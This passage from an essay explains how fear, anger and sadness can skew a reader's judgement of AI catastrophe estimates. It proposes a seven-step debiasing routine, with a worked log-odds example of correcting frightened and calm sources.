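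Another study supports the broader idea that different unpleasant emotions have different effects. After the September 11 attacks, a nationally representative sample of Americans read either a frightening news story about anthrax or an infuriating one about people celebrating the attacks. Lerner and colleagues report that the frightened group then saw more risk in the world and the angry group saw less, even for dangers unrelated to terrorism. They suggest that fear makes people feel uncertain and not in control, while anger makes them feel that events are predictable and that someone is in charge of them.

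A reader who is furious with AI companies might therefore underestimate the danger, although most people would expect anger to raise the estimate. In other studies the review describes, happy and angry people both paid more attention to a speaker's expertise and less to the quality of the argument. Sadness usually makes people think more carefully, but they can also concentrate harder on a misleading number and move their estimate further towards it.

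### A routine for reading catastrophe estimates

A reader can combine the more promising techniques into a routine that takes perhaps an hour, spread over two days. Nobody has tested the routine as a whole, or tested any of its steps on estimates of AI catastrophe. The right-hand column shows how much support each step has from research on other topics.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. Write down an estimate before seeing anyone else's. | Inferred. Warnings do little to stop anchoring, so it should be easier to avoid the number than to resist it. |
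| 2. Note any strong mood and whether it has a cause unrelated to AI. | Direct but mixed. This has removed the effect of a mood in some experiments, and failed or led to overcorrection in others. |
| 3. Write the discount rule as an if–then plan. | Partly direct. If–then plans changed choices in bargaining, but they haven't been shown to improve accuracy. |
| 4. Read the arguments without names, numbers or emotive wording, then estimate again. | Inferred from theories of bias that favour avoiding biasing information over correcting for it. |
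| 5. Look at the names and numbers, and apply the rule to both camps. | Inferred. It follows from the arithmetic of bias, not from an experiment. |
| 6. Explain the result to someone whose opinion on AI is unknown. | Direct for accountability, which reduced the effect of unrelated anger. The advice about whom to choose is inferred. |
| 7. Return after at least a day, assume the answer was wrong, estimate again and average the two. | Direct for second guesses about measurable quantities. Mixed for the delay. |

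Step 4 needs a helper, because nobody can hide a name from themselves after reading it. A friend could help, and so could a language model, since Chen and Eger found that a model could make arguments less emotional while largely preserving their content. Anonymity will be imperfect, because many readers would recognise Yudkowsky's arguments without his name.

The rule in step 3 has to define what counts as evidence of bias and how far to move the estimate. A strict version might be: "If a source's past forecasts or estimates of other risks show a consistent error, I'll correct for that error. If all I have is the source's tone, I'll change nothing." A more suspicious reader might shift every visibly distressed source's estimate down by 1 log-odds unit and every visibly calm source's estimate up by the same amount. That adjustment is a guess, but writing it down first at least stops the reader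 from choosing its size after seeing whose estimate it will affect.

Suppose the suspicious reader reaches 8% at step 4. At step 5 the reader learns that the two sources are the frightened researcher, who estimated 50%, and the relaxed engineer, who estimated 0.1%. The reader then averages all three estimates in log-odds.

| Sources corrected by 1 unit | Result |
|---|---|
| Neither | 4.2% |
| Both | 4.2% |
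| Only the researcher | 3.1% |
| Only the engineer | 5.8% |

Correcting both sources leaves the average unchanged because the two shifts cancel. If the reader corrects only one, the choice of which one changes the answer by nearly a factor of two. The reader may not notice the one-sided correction, since either correction alone looks like ordinary caution about an emotional source.

At step 7, the reader comes back two days later and makes a fresh estimate of 9% without looking at the old one. Averaging this with 4.2% in log-odds gives 6.2%. The reader's own two estimates differ by 0.8 log-odds units, almost as much as the 1 unit the rule allows for a source's fear or calm.
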